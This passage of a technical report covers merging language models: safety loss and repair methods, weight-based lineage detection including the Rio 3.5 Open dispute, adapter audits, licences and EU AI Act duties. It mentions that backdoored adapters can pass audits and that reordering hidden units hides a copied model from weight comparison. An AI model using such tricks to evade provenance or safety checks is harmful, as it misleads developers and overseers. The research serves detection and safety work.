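Roy and colleagues merged specialists with a safety-tuned model in five model families. On Llama-3 8B, plain averaging produced a model that gave toxic output 22.7% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the instruction-tuned starting point, even though one parent was safety-tuned. AlignMerge lowered the rate to 8.3%, close to the safety-tuned parent's 6.1%. The method of Hammoud and colleagues lowered it to 10.5%, and SafeMerge, which replaces a layer's changes with the safety-tuned model's if the two point in different directions, lowered it to 11.8%.

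AlignMerge was only slightly less useful than the better specialist, scoring 82.0 against 83.1 for following instructions and 79.6 against 80.3 for reasoning. Removing either safety term raised toxicity to about 14%, so both seem to contribute. Roy and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, and their main comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. They also report improvements in A, but the toxicity figures are better evidence because the method optimizes A directly.

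### Adding safety back afterwards

A developer who has only the finished model can try adding the safety training back. RESTA, a method Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with task arithmetic. It subtracts the weights of a model's unsafe version from those of its safe version and adds a fraction of the difference to the model that needs repair.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, propose a smaller patch, SDA. They compute a steering vector v from the original safety-trained model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then use it to change the weight tables W that write to the residual stream:

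new W = W + λv(vᵀW)

This strengthens any part of each layer's output that points along v. If v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, an output of (2, 3) becomes (2.4, 3). Harmless prompts can also produce some output along v, which may be one reason the patch increases over-refusal. Finding v takes a minute or two on one graphics processor for the smaller models, and the same patch fits every model fine-tuned from the same original. Developers can load or remove it like any other adapter.

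Han and Takahashi compared SDA with RESTA and with SafetyLock, which changes activations while the model runs. They tested public models that other people had fine-tuned, using 15 benchmarks. The table gives the average change in each score on a 100-point scale. Positive numbers are improvements, so a negative number for harmless requests means more over-refusal.

| Models repaired | Method | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
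|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from Llama-3.2-1B | RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Eight from Llama-3.2-1B | SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| Eight from Llama-3.2-1B | SDA | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Four from Qwen3-1.7B | SDA | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Four from Llama-3.1-8B | SDA | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Four from Qwen3.5-27B | SDA | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

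On the Llama-3.2-1B models, SDA gives the largest gain on harmful requests, but RESTA matches its average over the four scores without increasing over-refusal. The figures for RESTA are fairly credible because Han and Takahashi were promoting a rival method. Testing only harmful requests isn't enough, since SafetyLock gains almost 6 points on those but loses almost 14 on harmless ones. SDA increases over-refusal more on the two bigger model families.

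The averages also hide the fact that SDA lowered the overall score of three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models. In the Qwen3-1.7B models, fine-tuning had not reduced safety on average. Their main fault was refusing harmless requests. They scored 20 points below the original model on this measure, and the patch lowered their score slightly further.

The patch's effect depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used to find v. The patch had made one Llama model and one Qwen model more prone to over-refusal. When Han and Takahashi replaced those prompts with ordinary instructions, the Llama model went from losing 4.8 points on harmless requests to gaining 1.2, and the Qwen model went from losing 4.2 points to gaining 4.5.

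The exact sizes of all these changes are uncertain. Three language models judged every answer by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of items. With a single judge, the apparent effect on harmful requests could change from a gain to a loss. Han and Takahashi also found v using different prompts from the same benchmarks they used for testing. They repaired fine-tuned models, so how well the patch works on merged models remains to be shown.

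### Restoring a few attention heads

A more selective repair copies activations from the safe original into the harmful model at a few attention heads. So far, only one researcher has tested this, in exploratory work on models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Doing this at 17 heads in a Qwen2.5-7B model raised its safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the original model's 30. Unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1, and accuracy on easy science questions didn't change. The repair was less complete on Llama-3.1-8B, where safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

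For the medical fault, the search for useful parts selected only attention heads, although it could also have selected pieces of the feed-forward blocks. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, however, found that most of the refusal behaviour came from feed-forward weights. Which parts to restore may therefore depend on the kind of harm.

A much simpler fix, putting three safe example answers in the prompt, did well on the same Qwen model. It gave 23 safe answers, although 9 were still unsafe. Restoring the heads also requires running the original model alongside the harmful one. Finding those heads requires questions that provoke the bad behaviour, which a developer won't have without knowing what the merged model does wrong.

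## Tracing, checking and answering for a combined model

Some of the repairs described above need the safe original of a faulty model, so a developer has to know which model that was. Combined models often come without a record of this. A model's lineage, the chain of models it descends from, also affects which faults it may have inherited, whose licence applies to it and who is responsible for it.

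### How much reuse leaves a record

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each model to the parents listed in its description. The resulting families vary a lot in size. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned and the rest were quantized copies, which store the same weights with less precision. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

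Recorded merges were much rarer than other kinds of reuse. They are also harder to map because a merged model has at least two parents, so its family is no longer a tree.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face held about 2.9 million models by July 2026. They cite an earlier count by Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues, in which more than 60% of models had no recorded parent. Some of those models may have no parent, but uploaders can leave the field blank and nobody checks what they enter, so merges may be more common than the records suggest.

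Model cards, the pages that document models, also get shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks the cards as automatically generated.

### Rio 3.5 Open, a merge that outsiders recognised

In June 2026 IplanRio, the technology company of Rio de Janeiro's city government, released Rio 3.5 Open, a language model with 397 billion weights. The company described it as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with further training and offered it under the permissive MIT licence, as reported in Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026).

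The developers of Nex-N2-Pro, another model built on Qwen 3.5, soon objected. Nex-AGI's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) describes the model as a merge of about 0.6 Nex-N2-Pro and 0.4 Qwen, and reports no evidence that IplanRio trained it.

*The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a post on the software blog AkitaOnRails, details the two kinds of evidence. First, Nex-AGI removed the built-in instruction telling the model that it was Rio, then asked it 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because a model can pick up another model's name from its training data.

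The weights are better evidence. If Rio is a mixture with a share α of Nex, then for every table of weights

Rio − Qwen = α × (Nex − Qwen)

Suppose three of Qwen's weights are (1.0, 2.0, −1.0) and the same weights in Nex are (1.5, 1.8, −0.6). Nex's changes from Qwen are then (0.5, −0.2, 0.4). If Rio's weights are (1.3, 1.88, −0.76), its changes are (0.3, −0.12, 0.24), which is exactly 0.6 of Nex's at every weight. Separate training would almost never produce the same ratio across billions of weights.

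Nex-AGI reported these results for the real models. The cosine measures how closely Rio's changes match Nex's in direction, with 1 meaning an exact match.

| Part of the model | Fitted share of Nex | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear attention | 0.586 | 0.984 |

A model lightly fine-tuned from Nex would have similar cosines, but its share would be close to 1. Rio's share is 0.57 to 0.59 in every part, which points to a merge. Between 1.4% and 3.2% of the squared length of Rio's changes doesn't lie along Nex's changes, which could be due to rounding, a slightly different recipe or a little extra training.

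IplanRio then changed its account of the model's origins. The revised model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, says the model was made by merging Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen and by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one's outputs. In the card, the team says it uploaded the merged version by mistake instead of the final distilled one, apologises, and promises the correct file.

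The makers confirm that the published file was a merge of these two models. The proportions still come only from Nex-AGI, which has an interest in the dispute. Neither AkitaOnRails nor tarruda, in the third-party compressed version *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, repeated the analysis. The upload mistake and the distilled model also remain unconfirmed. On 20 June the model card still listed the new file as forthcoming.

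The dispute affects who gets credit for the model's performance. Exame reports a project member's claim that the Qwen base scored 80.9 on a mathematics test, and that training raised the score to 84.5 and a reasoning technique raised it to 89.5. If the team measured the 84.5 on the merged file, the gain may have come from Nex. In AkitaOnRails' own programming test, which had only one task, Nex-N2-Pro scored 83 out of 100 and the Qwen base scored 42. If the team measured the 84.5 on the distilled model, outsiders can't check it without that model's file.

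### Reading a merge recipe from sampled weights

Nex-AGI already suspected that its own model was an ancestor, but a general lineage test has to compare a model with many possible ancestors. Downloading them all would be slow, so Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights, instead of about 15 gigabytes.

From each weight table it uses, the tool takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. A fixed formula chooses the positions from the table's role, layer and size, so two models of the same shape always supply numbers from the same places. The tool compares models in four ways:

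- how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer
- the normalization settings and biases
- the cosine between the sampled weights
- the largest singular values of some tables, which measure how strongly a table stretches its inputs in different directions

A simple statistical model turns these comparisons into a probability that one model descends from the other.

For a merge, the sampled numbers follow the same recipe as the full weights. Write y for the samples from the suspected merge and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for those from the candidate parents. The tool looks for shares α that make

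y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with the shares adding up to 1

Ordinary least squares works badly here because the parents usually have a common ancestor, and the cosine between their weights is often above 0.99. Many different mixtures then fit almost equally well. Making the shares add up to 1 lets the tool subtract one candidate, preferably the common ancestor, from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

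The terms on the right are now task vectors. Task vectors from separate training runs tend to be nearly perpendicular, so their shares are easy to tell apart. For one task vector d and the suspect's change r, the best share is the dot product of r and d divided by the squared length of d. In the three-weight example, this is 0.27/0.45 = 0.6.

A good fit doesn't prove that a model is a merge, because adding a second candidate always reduces the error a little. The tool therefore calculates the fraction of the best single parent's error that the mixture removes. An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge with later fine-tuning scores about 0.4. A fine-tuned model that is not a merge but shares an ancestor with the candidates scores about 0.25. The tool reports a merge only when the score is at least 0.30. Rio would score roughly 0.75 to 0.84 if Nex-AGI's figures are correct and "error" in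 them means distance.

### Guarding against false accusations

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed merge. They cite a 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a weight pattern in Pangu and the corresponding pattern in a Qwen model. The figure was hard to interpret until people could compare it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. modelDNA prints baseline values for unrelated models beside its own scores.

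The tool also reports a match only when the probability is at least 0.90, and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved. If it can't calculate one of the four comparisons, it uses the average for unrelated models, so missing data never counts as evidence of descent. An empty parent field doesn't count against a model, because the tool flags an inconsistency only when the weights contradict an explicit claim by the uploader.

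In a test on real models with documented origins, modelDNA ranked the true parent first for all 13 models in the main comparison. It gave none of 107 wrong pairs a probability of 0.90 or more. However, a true error rate of nearly 3% could plausibly produce the same result, and one scan compares a model with 37 possible ancestors, so even a low error rate could lead to false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no pair fell in the unresolved range, but their highest-scoring wrong pair scored 0.66, which is within that range.

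The tests on merges used models whose creators had published the recipe. NeuralPipe-7B mixes two Mistral models in proportions that change from layer to layer. The tool's estimates of these proportions correlated with the published values at 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the feed-forward blocks. Monarch-7B combines three models with DARE and TIES. Its creator used shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

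But the tool didn't classify Monarch as a merge. DARE's random deletions added so much noise that the mixture's error was only 22% lower than the best single parent's, a smaller reduction than an ordinary fine-tuned relative can reach. Lowering the threshold enough to catch Monarch would therefore also flag some fine-tuned models as suspected merges.

The result also depends on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch, and when Monarch was on the list, the tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000. Without Monarch, the tool divided the shares among older ancestors and gave one grandparent 0.44, which reflects the model's ancestry but not how it was built.

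The test misses some grafts. It reported "no match" for SOLAR, which has more layers than its parent because its developers stacked two copies. Distillation leaves no trace because it copies behaviour without copying weights. Someone who wants to hide a copy can also reorder its hidden units. This doesn't change the outputs, as the two-unit networks at the start showed, but it ruins any weight-by-weight comparison. Reordering doesn't change the singular values either, so modelDNA treats a match on them alone as a warning sign, though more elaborate disguises can defeat it.

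### Finding a parent from likelihoods

Many companies offer models through an online service without releasing the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) traces which models were fine-tuned from which, using only the probabilities that each model gives to chosen texts. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of the training examples, and a child model tends to inherit this increase from its parent.

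For a possible parent f and child m, they measure the average change in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability, averaged over tokens) on each task. A true parent should differ from its child on one task only, the one that the developers used to make the child. The score is

score = largest increase − the larger of (second-largest increase, largest decrease)

Suppose developers fine-tuned a base model on mathematics and then on translation. Compared with its mathematics-trained parent, the final model gains 0.5 on translation and nothing elsewhere, so the parent scores 0.5. Compared with the base, it gains 0.5 on translation and 0.4 on mathematics, so the base scores only 0.1. Compared with a relative that learned summarization instead of translation, it might gain 0.5 on translation and lose 0.3 on summarization, so the relative would score 0.2. The method then chooses the family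 tree with the highest total score.

Unlike a similarity score, this shows which model is the parent, because swapping parent and child turns the increase into a decrease. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees and identified the right parent 74% of the time when they used the training examples. With other examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 55.8%, compared with 50.7% for a method based on output similarity and 31.7% for guessing that every model descends directly from the base. On trees built from an 8-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy fell to 23.3%, worse than guessing the base every time.

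These tests also assumed that the investigator had every model in the family, a list of all the tasks, and usually the base model. The method gives every model exactly one parent, so it excludes merges. Weights are much better evidence where they are available. A method that measured distances between weights found every parent-child link in the same trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

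### What developers can check before combining parts

Lineage tests work on finished models. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked adapters before anyone merged them. An adapter passed if its settings file named exactly the base model under test and if the change it makes to the weights was large enough to matter. LoRA stores this change as the product of two small tables, B and A, with a scaling factor s, so they measured the total size

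√(Σ ‖sBA‖²)

summed over all the layers that the adapter changes. The minimum was 1.0.

Forty adapters were picked at random from Hugging Face search results for each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only six of the 80 passed, all of them for Llama. Eighteen failed to load. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 made almost no change to the weights.

The result shows how easily someone who picks adapters from search results could apply one to the wrong version. It doesn't show that 74 of the 80 adapters were defective. Most of the Mistral adapters were made for version 0.1 or 0.2 and may work well with those versions. The search engine's ranking also affected which adapters were sampled. If the comparison of names was literal, it would have rejected adapters that name another upload of the same base model.

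The mistake can have serious consequences. Aharon and colleagues added adapters to Llama at full strength and measured its accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

| Adapters added | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Four that passed | 61.5 | 47.6 |
| The same four and one that changes almost nothing | 61.2 | 47.6 |
| The same four and one made for Llama 3 | 38.1 | 40.9 |

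They blame the last drop on the mismatch between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. But that adapter's total change had a size of 46, nearly three times the largest among the other four, and large changes damage merges even when the base model matches. Running the adapter on Llama 3 would have distinguished between the two explanations.

A quick behaviour test on ten short prompts missed the problem, because the wrong-base adapter changed the model's predictions no more than some of the good adapters did. The declared base exposed it, but an uploader can declare the wrong base too. An adapter contains only changes to the base's weights, so nobody can sample the weights themselves from it, as modelDNA does with a full model. A digital fingerprint of the exact base file, stored with the adapter, would identify the base more reliably than a name.

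The audit doesn't test whether an adapter is good. The mathematics adapter that passed lowered the GSM8K score by nearly 5 points when used alone, and the programming adapter lowered the HumanEval score by 3, which is within the margin of error. An adapter with a hidden backdoor could also pass. Testing each adapter alone would catch the weak ones, but adapters that are safe alone may be unsafe when combined, so the finished model needs its own tests.

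### Conflicting licences

A developer can also check the licences beforehand. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 15% of them. Most changes were from stricter terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its terms. But its most common replacements were Apache-2.0 and MIT, which have no such restrictions. Some of these uploaders probably dropped conditions that still applied, although a different licence doesn't prove a breach.

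The conflict over Rio was mild. Both parents use the Apache-2.0 licence, which lets people modify and sell a model and put their own terms on their changes. They must still include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark modified files. AkitaOnRails, whose author isn't a lawyer, argues that IplanRio could offer its own additions under MIT but couldn't use MIT to cancel these duties. The problem is easy to fix, and tarruda's version credits both parents and carries the Apache licence.

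Some combinations have no such solution. Suppose one parent uses the Creative Commons licence BY-NC-SA, which forbids commercial use and requires derivatives to carry the same licence. The other uses the GPL, which requires derivatives to keep its terms and add no further restrictions. A merged model can't satisfy both. The creator can't license the two halves separately either, because both parents contribute to every averaged weight. Adapters and connectors at least leave the parts in separate files. Whether copyright protects weights at all is still unsettled, so it is uncertain how far a court would enforce such terms.

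### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026.

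Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much computation the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A modifier who becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has obligations only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

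A merge falls far below any of these thresholds. Suppose training an original model with 397 billion weights took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁴. Mixing two such models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, which is roughly a trillionth of the threshold. Distillation after the merge would count as training, but it would have to be enormous to reach 10²⁴.

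The donor's training arguably should count too, since the merge brings its effects into the recipient, but including it would make little difference when both models share an ancestor. Only the donor's fine-tuning is new in that case, and fine-tuning rarely uses a third as much compute as the original training. Almost nobody who merges models becomes a provider on the compute test alone. The threshold is only indicative, however, so the Commission could still decide that a particular merge changed a model significantly.

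The amount of computation a merge takes is a poor guide to how much it changes the model. Moving Gemma's weights a tenth of the way back towards its base model takes almost no computation, but it removed most of what tuning had added to its score on a toxicity test. The original developers remain responsible for the models they released, but their documentation doesn't describe the combined model.

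Other rules may fill some of the gap. A company that builds a merged model into a product takes on the duties that apply to that product. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover most hobbyists.

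### The case for and against duties on modifiers

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, argued in 2025 that the law should use a test that combines a compute threshold with an assessment of whether a modification creates or increases risks. This test could cover a merge that weakens refusals, which a compute threshold alone can't. Whoever makes a merge is often the only person who knows the recipe, and is in the best position to check the result before releasing it.

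Open-source groups have resisted such duties. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others asked legislators not to regulate developers merely for collaborating on open-source components or publishing them. They feared that rules designed for large companies would burden volunteers and small firms. A person who merges two downloaded models usually has no access to their training data, so couldn't document it. Heavy duties might also give people a reason to hide which models they merged.

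These objections are much weaker against a duty to name the parents, give the merging coefficients and report tests of the finished model. The recipe fits in a few lines, and developers who choose coefficients by testing already have some of the test results. AkitaOnRails thinks one sentence crediting both parents from the start would have avoided 90% of the controversy over Rio. Outsiders could check many such records against the weights, but stacked or distilled models would still need other evidence.
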